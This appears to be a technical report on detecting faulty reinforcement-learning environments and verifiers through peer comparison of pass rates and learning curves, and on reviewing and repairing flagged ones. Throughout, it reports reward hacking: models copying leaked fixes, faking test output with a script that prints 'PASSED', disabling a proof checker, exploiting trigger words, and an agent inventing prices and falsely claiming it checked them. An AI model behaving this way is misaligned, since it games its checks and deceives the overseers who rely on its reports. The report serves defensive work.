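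The weights are useful only if faults cause the signs to occur together. The signs might instead occur together because one supplier writes poor documentation and also leaves the network open. Before trusting the weights, the developer should inspect them and compare scores within each supplier. The insurance evidence doesn't settle whether the weights can be trusted. According to Phua and colleagues, Brockett's team described its results as consistent with human experts and regression scores, which shows agreement with other judgments, not with proven fraud. PRIDIT does have one practical advantage, since it can score a new environment before the model has attempted any tasks.

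### What the benchmarks found

No benchmark tests outlier detectors on training environments, but two large ones compare them on ordinary tables of data. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 methods on 57 datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. None of the 14 methods that work without labels was statistically better than the rest.

The type of anomaly mattered much more. When Han and colleagues planted anomalies of known types, LOF was best at finding points that are odd only relative to their neighbourhood. KNN, which uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, was best at finding points far from everything and "dependency anomalies", which break the usual relationships between measures, as M does. LOF came second on dependency anomalies but did poorly on clustered anomalies.

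Almost every method that works without labels does worse when faults are repeated. When Han and colleagues duplicated each anomaly up to six times, the median performance of these methods fell by 16%, while methods trained on labels barely changed. Environments built from one faulty template are close to duplicates, so these methods may have the same problem with them. With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most methods that combine labelled and unlabelled data beat the best method without labels. The results of every review are therefore worth keeping as labels.

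In *MacrOData* (2026), Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues argue that the outliers in ADBench mostly resemble random noise spread over all measures, which favours simple distance methods. They assembled 2,446 datasets and ranked 14 detectors. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) compared 17 methods on 47 of the ADBench datasets. The table gives results from both papers for some of the detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal case, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

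| Detector | Average rank of 14 in MacrOData (lower is better) | Mean AUC on 47 ADBench datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 4.84 | Not tested |
| EGMM | 4.88 | Not tested |
| LOF | 6.20 | 0.658 |
| KNN | 6.68 | 0.729 |
| One-class support vector machine | 8.15 | 0.730 |
| Isolation forest | 9.56 | 0.762 |

The order of the last four is reversed. One likely reason is that the outliers are of different kinds. Another is that the MacrOData detectors learned only from normal cases, and LOF may suffer more than an isolation forest when some of a point's neighbours are anomalies. A developer can't be sure of having a sample without anomalies, so the isolation forest's low rank in MacrOData is weak evidence against using it on environments. Every MacrOData dataset also has at least 1,000 rows, and most developers have far fewer environments than that.

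OutFormer is a neural network trained in advance to find outliers in new tables without tuning. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) introduced both OutFormer and two of the three dataset collections in MacrOData, so an independent test would be useful. Neither column includes the robust Mahalanobis distance. The most similar method included is EGMM, which combines many Gaussian mixture models. A mixture with only one component ranks cases by Mahalanobis distance, so EGMM's strong result is mildly encouraging for the robust Mahalanobis distance.

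### Choosing a method

The number of environments a developer has usually rules out most of the options. With fewer than about 15 peers and no larger collection to draw on, separate robust z-scores are the best the data can support, though they will miss cases like M. With 30 or more peers and two or three measures, the robust Mahalanobis distance is a sensible default. A developer with small peer groups but a hundred or more environments in total can use the same distance on the pooled z-scores.

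An isolation forest is a good option when there are several hundred environments and more than about ten measures, especially if the relationships between measures are curved. Its inputs should still be peer-adjusted. LOF is worth adding when some families remain much more varied than others after adjustment, but not when many environments share a template. PRIDIT suits checklists, and its score is best kept separate from scores based on rollouts so that each can be used to check the other.

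Reviewers need to know why an environment was flagged, which favours the simpler methods. A z-score identifies one unusual measure, and a Mahalanobis distance can be traced to an unusual combination, such as an environment that started far too low for one the model learned so quickly. An isolation forest gives only a score based on the average path length through hundreds of random trees, so a reviewer who receives a score of 0.76 still has to find out what is odd. A report that uses any combined score should also list the separate z-scores with their signs.

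## What tests show about finding faulty environments this way

Nobody appears to have published a field test of peer comparison on training environments. Such a test would rank a developer's environments by suspicion score, send the highest-ranked ones to reviewers, and count how many more faults the reviewers find in those than in a random selection. The nearest evidence comes from an audit of coding tasks, statistics that pick out bad benchmark questions, language models that judge rollouts in groups, and training runs with deliberately broken verifiers. Large faults seem to show up in pass rates and learning curves, but so do harmless differences in difficulty.

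### A high pass rate mostly shows that a task is passable

Rajan's audit comes closest to a direct test because it combines confirmed faults with pass rates from many models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 of the audit's 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The 134 public submissions passed these 28 tasks 63.5% of the time on average and the other 21 tasks 25.7% of the time. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, the gap was 28.6 points.

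When tasks are compared with peers of similar difficulty rating, the faulty ones stand well above their peers. Random sets of tasks matched on difficulty almost never had a gap that large, but 9% did once Rajan also matched on whether the attacker could pass the task at all.

The attacking model could pass only 32 of the 49 tasks, honestly or not. Those 32 include all 28 hackable tasks, because a task counts as hackable only if some attack passes its tests. Flagging all 32 gives a gap of 27.1 points, almost the same as flagging only the 28.

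Rajan then repeated the attack twice more and pooled the results. The table shows the gap for several sets of flagged tasks, with the share of random sets that had a gap at least as large.

| Flagged tasks | Gap (points) | Random sets matched on difficulty | Matched also on passability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 flagged in the paper's first version | 14.1 | 8% | Not reported |
| 11 of those that later checks confirmed | 7.6 | 25% | 50% |
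| 28 hackable in one run | 28.6 | Under 0.1% | 9% |
| 32 that the attacker could pass in that run | 27.1 | 0.1% | Not applicable |
| 29 hackable in at least two of three runs | 30.9 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 35 hackable in any of three runs | 36.6 | Under 0.1% | 1.8% |

With three runs, hackable tasks have higher pass rates than other passable tasks. But this result depends on few comparisons, because only four of the 39 tasks the attacker passed at least once were never hacked.

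A developer who ranks environments by pass rate should expect the same thing. A task ranks near the top mostly because models can solve it, and weak tests raise its rank a little. Matching tasks on human ratings of difficulty did not remove the difference. Some of the difference may come from tests that are too strict. The attacker could not pass 17 of the 21 tasks that had no confirmed hack, and some of those may have tests that reject correct fixes, as OpenAI found in many of the benchmark's hard tasks.

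The first two rows of the table show how convincing a weak result can look. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Rajan reported the 14.1-point gap for 14 tasks that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, appeared to have hacked. The gap went in the same direction for 123 of the 134 submissions. This agreement is weak evidence because all the submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so a few easy tasks among the 14 would raise nearly every submission's score on them. Rajan later found that three of the 14 tasks had passed only with the correct fix. Without those three, the gap was 7.6 points, which a quarter of the random sets matched, and he withdrew his earlier reading. The same mistake is easy to make with environments, where thousands of rollouts can make a result look secure even though it depends on a handful of environments.

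Real models also exploit weak tests less often than an attacker can. Rajan found hacks for 9 of the 112 tasks in another coding benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1. He also checked 1,344 passing patches from five of the benchmark's leading models and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The rate was higher in the training data he audited, where he has confirmed 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 rewarded trajectories (6.5%). Both rates are lower bounds, and language models made the final judgments.

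Even if 6.5% of passes were wrong, the fault would be hard to see in an environment's pass rate. At a pass rate of 60%, the false accepts would add 3.9 points, which is less than the 4.5-point standard deviation among the healthy one-file environments in the running example. Peer comparison is much better suited to large leaks, such as the downloadable fixes that Zarov and colleagues found.

The audit is a limited test of peer comparison. Its 49 tasks come from only two code repositories, and it compares single tasks, whereas an environment's pass rate averages over many. Averaging should remove random differences in how easily tasks can be passed, but not systematic ones. Whether a task counts as "hackable" also depends on which model attacks it and what that model is shown. Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 57.8%, but Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%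 when Rajan stopped showing it the beginning of the correct fix.

### Benchmark questions with odd patterns of answers

Researchers have had more success at finding bad benchmark questions from response patterns. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, started from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. They assumed that a benchmark measures a single ability, in which case the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

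$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. Under this formula, a more able model has a better chance on every question. Results on any two questions should therefore be positively correlated across models. A question that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest is suspect, perhaps because its answer key is wrong and the best models lose marks for being right.

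The method caught a faulty question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. Models that answered $7 passed, but models that answered $7.00 failed, even though the prices in the question are written in that style, such as $0.25. A training verifier could easily produce this kind of false reject.

Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by average correlation, and reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. That is a strong result, but how far it beats random choice depends on how common flaws are. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a separate inspection of the first 100 questions found about 30 faulty, nearly all because of the automatic grading. At that rate, even a perfect detector could find only about 3.3 times as many faulty questions as a random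 selection of the same size. The reviewers may also have been more likely to find fault with questions they knew the method had flagged.

The method needs many different models. Its precision on GSM8K rose with the number of models and with the number of organisations that built them, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Saved versions of the one model a developer is training are not a comparable set, because they share most of their strengths and weaknesses. Running a few dozen outside models on a small probe set from each environment might be affordable for short tasks but would be expensive for sessions that last hours.

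Correlation may also miss some leaked answers. If every model can use the leak, scores in that environment will have little to do with ability, so their correlation with scores in other environments will be low. But if stronger models are better at finding the leak, they will score higher there, just as they do in a healthy environment. The difference between Rajan's two attackers suggests that this could be common.

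Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, drop the assumption about the exact shape of the curve. For each pair of questions, they find the best prediction of one result from the other that never decreases as the predictor rises. They then calculate the share of variance it explains:

$$R^2_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{\sum_r \left(y_{rj} - \hat{f}(y_{ri})\right)^2}{\sum_r \left(y_{rj} - \bar{y}_j\right)^2}$$

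Here $y_{rj}$ is the result of model $r$ on question $j$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the average result on that question, and $\hat{f}$ is the fitted prediction. The value gets a minus sign if the two questions are negatively associated. A question's score is the average of this value over all the other questions, and the questions with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The coefficient had an AUC of 0.91 on high-school mathematics, 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.86 on five subjects from the exam-style benchmark MMLU. Ordinary correlation did about as well, with 0.89, 0.87 and 0.87. A developer could therefore start with the simpler statistic and lose very little.

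At the same AUC, the share of flagged questions that are actually bad can vary widely, depending on how common bad questions are. Suppose that there are 1,000 questions, that the scores of good and bad ones follow normal curves of equal width, and that the AUC is 0.87. If 10% of the questions are bad, about 32 of the 50 most suspicious will be bad, compared with 5 in a random 50. If only 1% are bad, about 5 of the 50 most suspicious will be, compared with 0.5 in a random 50. Judging by Anthropic's figure of over 10%, faults in training environments are common enough for a detector of this quality to be useful.

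Some of these AUC figures may be too high. The labels of bad questions came from the review by Truong and colleagues and from one earlier study of GSM8K and high-school mathematics. For the five MMLU subjects, reviewers seem to have checked mainly questions that correlation had already flagged. If the evaluation counts unreviewed questions as good, it favours statistics that resemble correlation. This may also partly explain why isolation forests did poorly. Their average rank was 66.67 among more than 100 statistics, compared with 12.67 for the new coefficient.

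Truong and colleagues found that each of their three statistics missed some bad questions that another caught. Requiring all three to agree improved the results at the top of the list but missed more faults overall. Hardy and colleagues warn that their coefficient may flag too many questions in a benchmark that measures several abilities. They recommend applying it within clusters of similar questions, which is like choosing an environment's peers before scoring it.

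The choice of models can change the results as much as the choice of questions. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models from weakest to strongest and had each one answer every question 20 times. They flagged a question if stronger models did worse on it by more than chance would explain. They flagged 3.79% of GSM8K questions when they used models from the Qwen2.5 family, and 28.13% when they used a mix of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek-based models.

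The questions had not become worse, so most of the extra flags presumably came from models with different strengths. Such models need not rank in the same order on one question as on the whole benchmark. Hu and colleagues state that a flag is a reason for review and does not confirm a defect. An environment developer who uses outside models should also expect the flags to depend on which models are used, and could repeat the ranking with several sets of models to see which flags remain.

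### Judging rollouts next to one another

Comparison can also help a reviewer who reads individual rollouts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic coding sessions. The model behaves honestly in 249 sessions and cheats in the rest, using one or more of 54 methods, such as editing the tests or writing code that works only for the tested inputs. Three software engineers checked the sessions. Language models looked for the cheating, reading sessions either one at a time or in groups of five or ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups.

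Those percentages are macro F1 scores, despite the paper's label of "Detection Rate". They reflect both missed hacks and false alarms, so they are not the share of hacks that the model caught. On a set where half the examples are hacks, random guessing would score about 50%. A model that never raised a false alarm there would score 45% if it caught 12% of the hacks, and 63% if it caught about a third. Comparison therefore improves detection substantially, but detection is still far from reliable.

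When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, every session it flagged contained a hack, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it saw sessions in groups of ten, the largest gain of any model.

All the models became better at naming the type of hack as the share of honest sessions in a group rose from 25% to 90%. This resembles masking in the statistical methods. A team could apply this by giving a model reviewer rollouts from a flagged environment along with some from environments that people have already checked.

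The experiment is weaker evidence about how to choose which environments to review, because its hacks are synthetic and it doesn't use pass rates. Its groups also appear to mix unrelated tasks. A developer could instead compare many rollouts of the same task, which might work better.

### What a broken verifier does to the learning curve

Egashira and colleagues provide the best evidence on learning speed, because they knew exactly what was wrong with each verifier. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and set the difficulty so that both would rise from about 20% to 90% correct with a sound verifier. They introduced one type of verifier error at a time and tracked the true share of correct answers.

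A buyer of environments cannot see that true share, so the last column of the table describes what the training log would probably show instead. That column is partly inferred from the experiment.

| Error in the verifier | True performance | Pass rate in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Rises later to a similar level | Slower rise |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises later to a similar level | Slow start, then catches up |
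| Rejects correct answers in English | Rises much later | Near zero, then climbs |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levels off too low | Near 100% by about step 50 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low | Rises towards 100% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to near zero | Rises towards 100% |

These curves mostly support comparing learning speeds. A rise from 20% to 90% is a change of 3.6 in log odds, spread over a run of up to 500 steps. If the near-miss verifier had started by accepting 30% of answers and reached 99% by step 50, the change would be 5.4 in a tenth of the time. A developer comparing that environment with sound arithmetic environments would easily notice the difference.

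However, the log can't show how serious the fault is. The words "Certainly" and "python" would produce similar pass rates, but a model that learned "Certainly" still did mostly correct arithmetic, while one that learned "python" wrote imitation code and invented the output. The "python" model's pass rate would be highest just as it stopped being able to do the task.

False rejects are visible only until the model learns to avoid what triggers them and its pass rate catches up. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector fail. A developer who compared only the final pass rates might miss these strange habits, which is another reason to measure often early in training.

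A verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of the final results. Egashira and colleagues removed half of the range that the near-miss verifier accepted, so that it tolerated errors on only one side of the right answer. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now consistently pushed the model towards errors in one direction.

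Some faults never affected the curve. When a trigger phrase was rare at the start and usually appeared in wrong answers, the model used it less and less and never learned to exploit it. Such an environment would pass a peer comparison even though its verifier was faulty, and a different model might start using the phrase. A normal score is therefore evidence about one model's training, and developers shouldn't treat it as lasting proof that the environment is sound.

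These results all come from one type of arithmetic task with simple, artificial errors. Real verifiers can have several faults at once, and their effects may partly cancel out. A leak that affects a tenth of the tasks would produce a much gentler curve than a verifier that accepts any answer containing the right word.

### Why the training record is not enough

Mathematically, no refinement of these statistics can prove that an environment is sound. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines whether the full record of training, including the tasks, responses, verifier decisions, model weights and gradients, can reveal that some accepted answers are wrong. The paper assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

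They compare two possible worlds in which the verifier accepts exactly the same answers. In the first, all of those answers are correct, and in the second, some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's decisions, so it runs the same way in both worlds and leaves a record with the same probability distribution. Any automatic monitor that reads only this record will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both. If it detects the wrong answers 80% of the time in the second world, it also raises a false alarm 80% of the time in the first.

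Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't tell which ones from the record alone. The same record could occur whether a given answer is correct or wrong, so however a monitor labels that answer, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases. For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without sometimes reducing the number of right ones.

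Adding more environments to the record doesn't avoid this result, because their pass rates come from verifiers too. Peer comparison gets its power from an assumption. Under the condition that no correct answers are rejected, an environment's pass rate is the share of rollouts that truly solve the task, $p$, plus the share that the verifier wrongly accepts, $h$. The difference between environment L and its peers is then

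$$\text{pass rate}_L - \text{pass rate}_{\text{peers}} = (p_L - p_{\text{peers}}) + (h_L - h_{\text{peers}})$$

In the running example, L passes 56% of rollouts and its peers pass about 18%, so the left side is about 38 points. Peer comparison assumes that the model is about equally good at solving the tasks in L and in its peers, which makes the first bracket close to zero and leaves about 38 points of extra false accepts. If L's tasks are much easier, the first bracket could be 38 points and the second zero, with the same measured pass rates.

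The assumption that peers are alike can easily be false. In Rajan's results, tasks with the same human difficulty rating still differed greatly in whether models could pass them. Matching on better attributes makes the assumption more believable but can't guarantee it. The comparison also fails when the peers share the fault, because $h$ is then high for both the environment and its peers and cancels out.

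Outside information about correctness can settle the question. Moya and colleagues model it as audits that reveal whether particular accepted answers are right, with each audit ruling out some of the possible worlds. A person who recognises a copied fix in a rollout also uses information that the verifier's decisions don't contain. Such information can also help during training. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct verifier once every ten steps largely repaired runs that had levelled off too low, while runs that had collapsed needed it every second step.

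It is even harder to tell whether a fault was deliberate, and some published poisoning attacks leave training performance almost unchanged, so they would not show up in pass rates or learning speeds.

### A test with planted faults

A team can test how well peer comparison works on its own environments by planting faults in sound ones and counting how many the ranking finds. Because the team knows where it planted each fault, it can also see which ones the method misses. This is hard to learn from a review of natural faults, where the team may know only about the ones the method found.

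The team starts with environments that people have checked by hand and makes faulty copies of some of them. The copies should cover several kinds of fault, because a detector that finds leaks may be useless for finding broken setups. The table lists six suggested kinds, and each should affect a different share of the tasks in different copies, such as 5%, 20% and 50%.

| Planted fault | How to create it | What it will probably do |
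|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Leave the official fix in the repository's history | Raise the pass rate, at once or after the model finds the fix |
| Loose tests | Delete some of the checks | Raise the pass rate slightly |
| Learnable trigger | Accept any answer that contains a chosen phrase | Cause a sudden rise |
| Strict format | Reject correct answers written in one common way | Delay learning |
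| Broken setup | Remove a file that some tasks need | Lower the pass rate and keep it low |
| Shared template fault | Plant the same leak in most of a family | Leave no outlier, or make sound environments look odd |

A single detection rate for leaks would hide how much the size of a detectable leak depends on the environment. In the running example, the healthy multi-file environments have an average pass rate of 18% with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so a pass rate has to be about 9 points too high to reach the limit of 3.5. If the model always uses a leaked fix when there is one, leaks in 11% of the tasks are enough to do this. The one-file environments average 63% with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the pass rate has to rise by 16 points, which requires leaks in about 42% of the tasks.

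Measuring the starting pass rate requires no training, so the team can test many copies with little compute. Measuring learning speed does require training. The team should train a small model and discard it afterwards, because tricks learned in faulty environments can spread to other tasks. For the same reason, each run should contain only a few planted faults.

The team also needs to hold out whole task families. It can use some families to choose the matching attributes, the number of peers and the threshold for flagging an environment, but it should then fix those choices and measure the results on the remaining families. Holding out individual environments is not enough, because others from the same family would still have influenced the choices. The people who plant the faults should not also tune the detector.

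Tests should report how many planted faults reviewers find per review under each method, with the same number of reviews for each. Peer comparison should be tested against random choice and against a whole-population detector, which uses the same formula but scores each environment against all the others, as the card fraud team did with bank accounts. If peer comparison doesn't find more faults than the whole-population detector, choosing peers was not worth the effort. Reviewers should get the environments in random order, with some unflagged ones mixed in, and without knowing which method selected them.

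A small test can show that a ranking beats random choice. Suppose 20 of 200 environments have planted faults, and reviewers can open 20 environments. If they choose at random, they will find two faults on average, and six or more less than 1% of the time. If they find ten by following a ranking, the ranking is clearly better than random choice.

Showing that peer comparison finds more faults than the whole-population detector takes many more planted faults. Suppose that, of 20 planted faults, peer comparison finds ten and the whole-population detector finds seven, including five that both find. Five faults are then found only by peer comparison and two only by the other detector. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. With 100 planted faults and the same proportions, the split would be 25 to 10, and the chance of one at least that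 uneven would be only about 2%. Most teams would have to combine several rounds of planting to reach 100 faults.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, since people tend to plant the kinds of faults they already know. A team that has repaired many environments, as Zarov and colleagues did, could supplement the planted faults by putting the unrepaired versions back among their old peers and seeing how high they rank. Those cases have the opposite bias, because they include only faults that somebody noticed, so it makes sense to report them separately.

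## From a ranked list to a decision about an environment

A suspicion score ranks environments, but a developer still has to decide how many to review and what to do with them. Even with a good detector, many flagged environments will be sound, because sound environments usually far outnumber faulty ones.

Bolton and Hand illustrate this with a detector that correctly classifies 99% of legitimate records and 99% of fraudulent ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, 100,000 records contain 100 frauds. The detector flags 99 of them, along with 999 legitimate records, so only about 9 in every 100 flags are correct.

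### How many flags are correct

Let $r$ be the share of environments that are faulty, $s$ the share of faulty ones that the method flags, and $f$ the share of sound ones that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

Suppose a developer has 5,000 environments, 1% of them faulty, and a method that flags 80% of the faulty environments and 2% of the sound ones. The method would produce 40 correct flags and 99 false ones, a precision of 29%. If 10% of the environments were faulty, which is close to what Anthropic found in its own collection, the same method would produce 400 correct flags and 90 false ones, a precision of 82%.

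Flags from people and models that read the tasks themselves have had fairly high precision. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents examine the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Maintainers eventually repaired 57.1% of the tasks the agents flagged, and the agents had flagged 71.4% of all the repaired tasks. But the agents' reports helped the maintainers decide what to repair, so these figures may be too favourable. Faults were also common in this benchmark, so flagging tasks at random would have had a precision of 31%.

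### The review budget sets the cut-off

With a lower cut-off, reviewers find more faults but have to review more environments for each fault they find. The table continues the example of 50 faulty environments in 5,000, assuming that the scores of sound and faulty environments follow normal curves of equal width.

| Environments reviewed | Faults found | Reviews per extra fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
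| 139 | 40 | 9 |
| 300 | 45 | Over 30 |

The number of environments a team can review depends on how long each review takes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged coding tasks, or about two hours per task. At that rate, inspecting ten tasks from each flagged environment would take about 20 hours per environment. A team with 1,000 hours could then review 50 environments, so the cut-off should be at the 50th environment on the ranked list.

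It may be worth paying for more reviews. At an assumed $100 an hour, a review costs $2,000, so a fault that takes 33 reviews to find costs $66,000. Mechanize estimates $2,400 of computing per task, so training on an environment with 250 tasks costs about $600,000. Finding the fault roughly pays for itself if the fault would have wasted a tenth of that money, even without counting the harm to the model's behaviour.

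### Combining several rankings

A developer may have separate rankings for pass rate, learning speed, unusual combinations of measures and a checklist of warning signs. Averaging the ranks works poorly because different faults affect different measures. An environment that ranks first for learning speed and 400th for pass rate has an average rank of about 200, so no reviewer will reach it.

Reviewing every environment that any ranking flags has the opposite problem. If five unrelated scores each wrongly flag 2% of sound environments, together they wrongly flag almost 10% of them, or about 476 in the example.

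A simple compromise is to fix the number of reviews and take environments from the top of each list in turn, skipping any already chosen. High and low scores should have separate lists, so that broken setups don't crowd out possible leaks. Closely related measures should share a list, or they will get too much influence, as the five related rankings did in the hospital study's vote.

The order of review should depend on how much damage each environment could do, as well as on its outlier score. In *FraudAuditor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), health insurance auditors start with the patient groups that could do the most damage, judging by group size and total claims. The equivalent for environments is the number of rollouts each one contributes to training. A moderately suspicious environment that supplies a tenth of all rollouts deserves an earlier review than a very suspicious one that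 supplies almost none.

### What the reviewer needs

A score of 21 doesn't tell a reviewer where to look. The table shows what a useful summary of L might contain.

| Item | Entry for L |
|---|---|
| Main reason for the flag | Pass rate of 56% at step 200, with a peer median of 18% (score 21) |
| Other unusual measure | Learning speed of 2.23, with a peer median of 0.71 (score 14) |
| Peers | G to K, all multi-file repairs that started at pass rates of 8% to 12% |
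| Result with other peers | −0.1 against all eleven other environments, −1.4 against the one-file environments |
| Measurement | 250 tasks, eight attempts each, same model and settings as the peers |
| Related environments | Others with the same supplier, template or base image |

The result with other peers shows that the flag depends on L's label as a multi-file repair, so the reviewer should check that label first.

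A case from Zhou and colleagues, whose software looks for patients who collude to buy drugs on insurance and resell them, shows why context matters. The software ranked one group as the second most suspicious because its members had made 140 visits to the same places at nearly the same times. An auditor examined their illnesses, prescriptions and costs, and found people with back pain and other chronic conditions who went to the same community hospital about once a week. She marked the group as normal and recorded her reason. She had earlier removed visits to public hospitals from the analysis, because these were so busy that they linked almost every patient to every other. Reviewers of environments should likewise be able to change the peer group and see the new score immediately.

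### Checks from cheap to costly

The reviewer first checks whether the measurement is right by confirming that the environment and its peers ran under the same conditions and that the supplier changed nothing between measurements. This takes minutes and needs no new rollouts.

Next, the reviewer reads some rewarded rollouts, or failed ones if the score is low. If L's true solve rate is close to its peers' 18%, about two thirds of its passes are false, and the chance that five randomly chosen passes from different tasks are all genuine is less than 1%. Smaller faults require much more reading. If 5% of passes are false, the reviewer needs to read 59 passes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false pass.

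Copying an answer proves that a leak exists, but not that the model needed it. During the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of them.

The third check is to run the reference solution, which must pass, and an empty submission, which must fail. A failed reference solution often means that a software package or website has changed since the supplier built the task. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check to find such changes because their cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks were affected. The check is easy to automate, so a developer could run it on every environment at delivery and at regular intervals.

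For tasks that produce numbers or tables, the reviewer can also corrupt the reference answer and see whether the verifier rejects it. Rajan tested 780 corrupted outputs from 40 scientific tasks, made by changes such as rescaling values or shuffling rows. The verifiers for five tasks accepted answers that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables with missing values in place of the main results.

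The fourth check is to grade the same rollouts with a second verifier, such as additional tests or a human expert. This verifier should run in a fresh copy of the environment. In the original SWE-Bench Pro setup, the verifier ran in the container the model had just used, so a program could earn full reward by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

The last check compares rewarded answers with the reference solution by running both on the same inputs. For each task in Rajan's audit, a language model wrote a short script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. He ran the script twice on the reference solution, discarded inputs whose results differed between the two runs, and then ran it on the rewarded answer.

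Running the comparison can be cheap. An audit of 384 rewarded rollouts from a public training set cost $2.51 and found nine wrong fixes. Most of the work is deciding which differences matter. In the audit of 873 patches described earlier, 169 differed from the reference on a case the instructions covered. Sixty of these were wrong fixes, and the model reviewer judged another 91 harmless and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the instructions more closely than the reference did.

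### What a rollout doesn't show

A rollout records what the model did, but may not show what reached the verifier. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem-proving task in which the model tried to alter a stored build file. The altered file never reached the verifier, so this apparent cheating did not earn the reward. The model earned it through a setting in its submission that switched off part of the proof checker.

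BenchShield records events on the computer that runs the task, including which files enter the verifier and where the reward comes from. It then gives one of four verdicts: the run was clean, a shortcut existed but the model didn't use it, the model tried or used a forbidden route, or the evidence is inconclusive. In 144 test runs, it reached a conclusive verdict on 126, and 121 of those were right (96%). A language model that read only the transcripts was right 36% of the time. Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where a verdict required evidence from the run itself, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

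Even with this evidence, BenchShield wrongly flagged three of the 50 honest runs on tasks with a shortcut and left another ten unclassified. The full analysis costs $5 to $10 per run, so it suits disputed cases better than routine screening.

A shortcut that the model has not used is still a reason to repair a training environment, because a later version of the model may find it. Whether the model has already used the shortcut matters when deciding whether to keep the training already done.

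How to fix a wrong reward depends on its cause. *AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) uses a language model to sort suspicious high-reward rollouts into reward hacking, judge failures, environment errors and overly permissive grading criteria. In one procurement task, the agent invented prices for groceries that weren't listed and claimed to have verified the total. In another, it chose the best combination of suppliers without doing the work needed to show it was the best. The second answer was correct, so whether it deserves a reward depends on what the developer wants the agent to learn.

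### Why repairs need execution

A language model can suggest a repair, but Rajan's results are a strong reason to run the repair before trusting it. He had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known hacks. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the correct patch, 65 (61.9%) failed, so adding them would have made the verifier reject correct answers. One test required a function meant to encode special characters to decode them instead.

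A model judge then assessed whether the tests blocked the hacks. In the run without a preliminary check on the correct patch, it classed 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Across all four runs, 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked a hack could be checked by execution, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of those 30, the test failed on the correct patch, and in the other 16 it passed on both the correct patch and the hack.

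Eight tasks are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and newer models may write better tests. A simple remedy for bad tests is to accept a new one only if the correct solution passes it and the known wrong answer fails it. With this rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set.

The checking program can also be faulty. One of Rajan's scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, skipped the rest and ran the tests without reporting an error.

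Dan and colleagues added a human check for repaired instructions. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new wording, and they applied the repair only if the engineer's solution passed. This catches instructions that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

Even a careful repair can leave other faults. When Rajan later attacked 100 of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks, he found hacks for 23. The engineers had mostly corrected instructions and grading scripts and written almost no new tests.

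### Keep, repair, suspend or remove

| Outcome | When it is appropriate | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The checks find no fault | Record the innocent explanation for the flag |
| Repair | The reviewer can locate the fault and verify a fix | Measure the repaired environment again with the same version of the model |
| Suspend | The review is unfinished and continued training could do serious harm | Stop training on it, but keep it for testing |
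| Remove | A repair is impossible or costs more than a replacement | Check related environments for the same fault |

After a repair, the pass rate should move in the expected direction. If closing L's leak leaves its pass rate at 56%, either the leak didn't cause the high score or the model has another way to use the leak.

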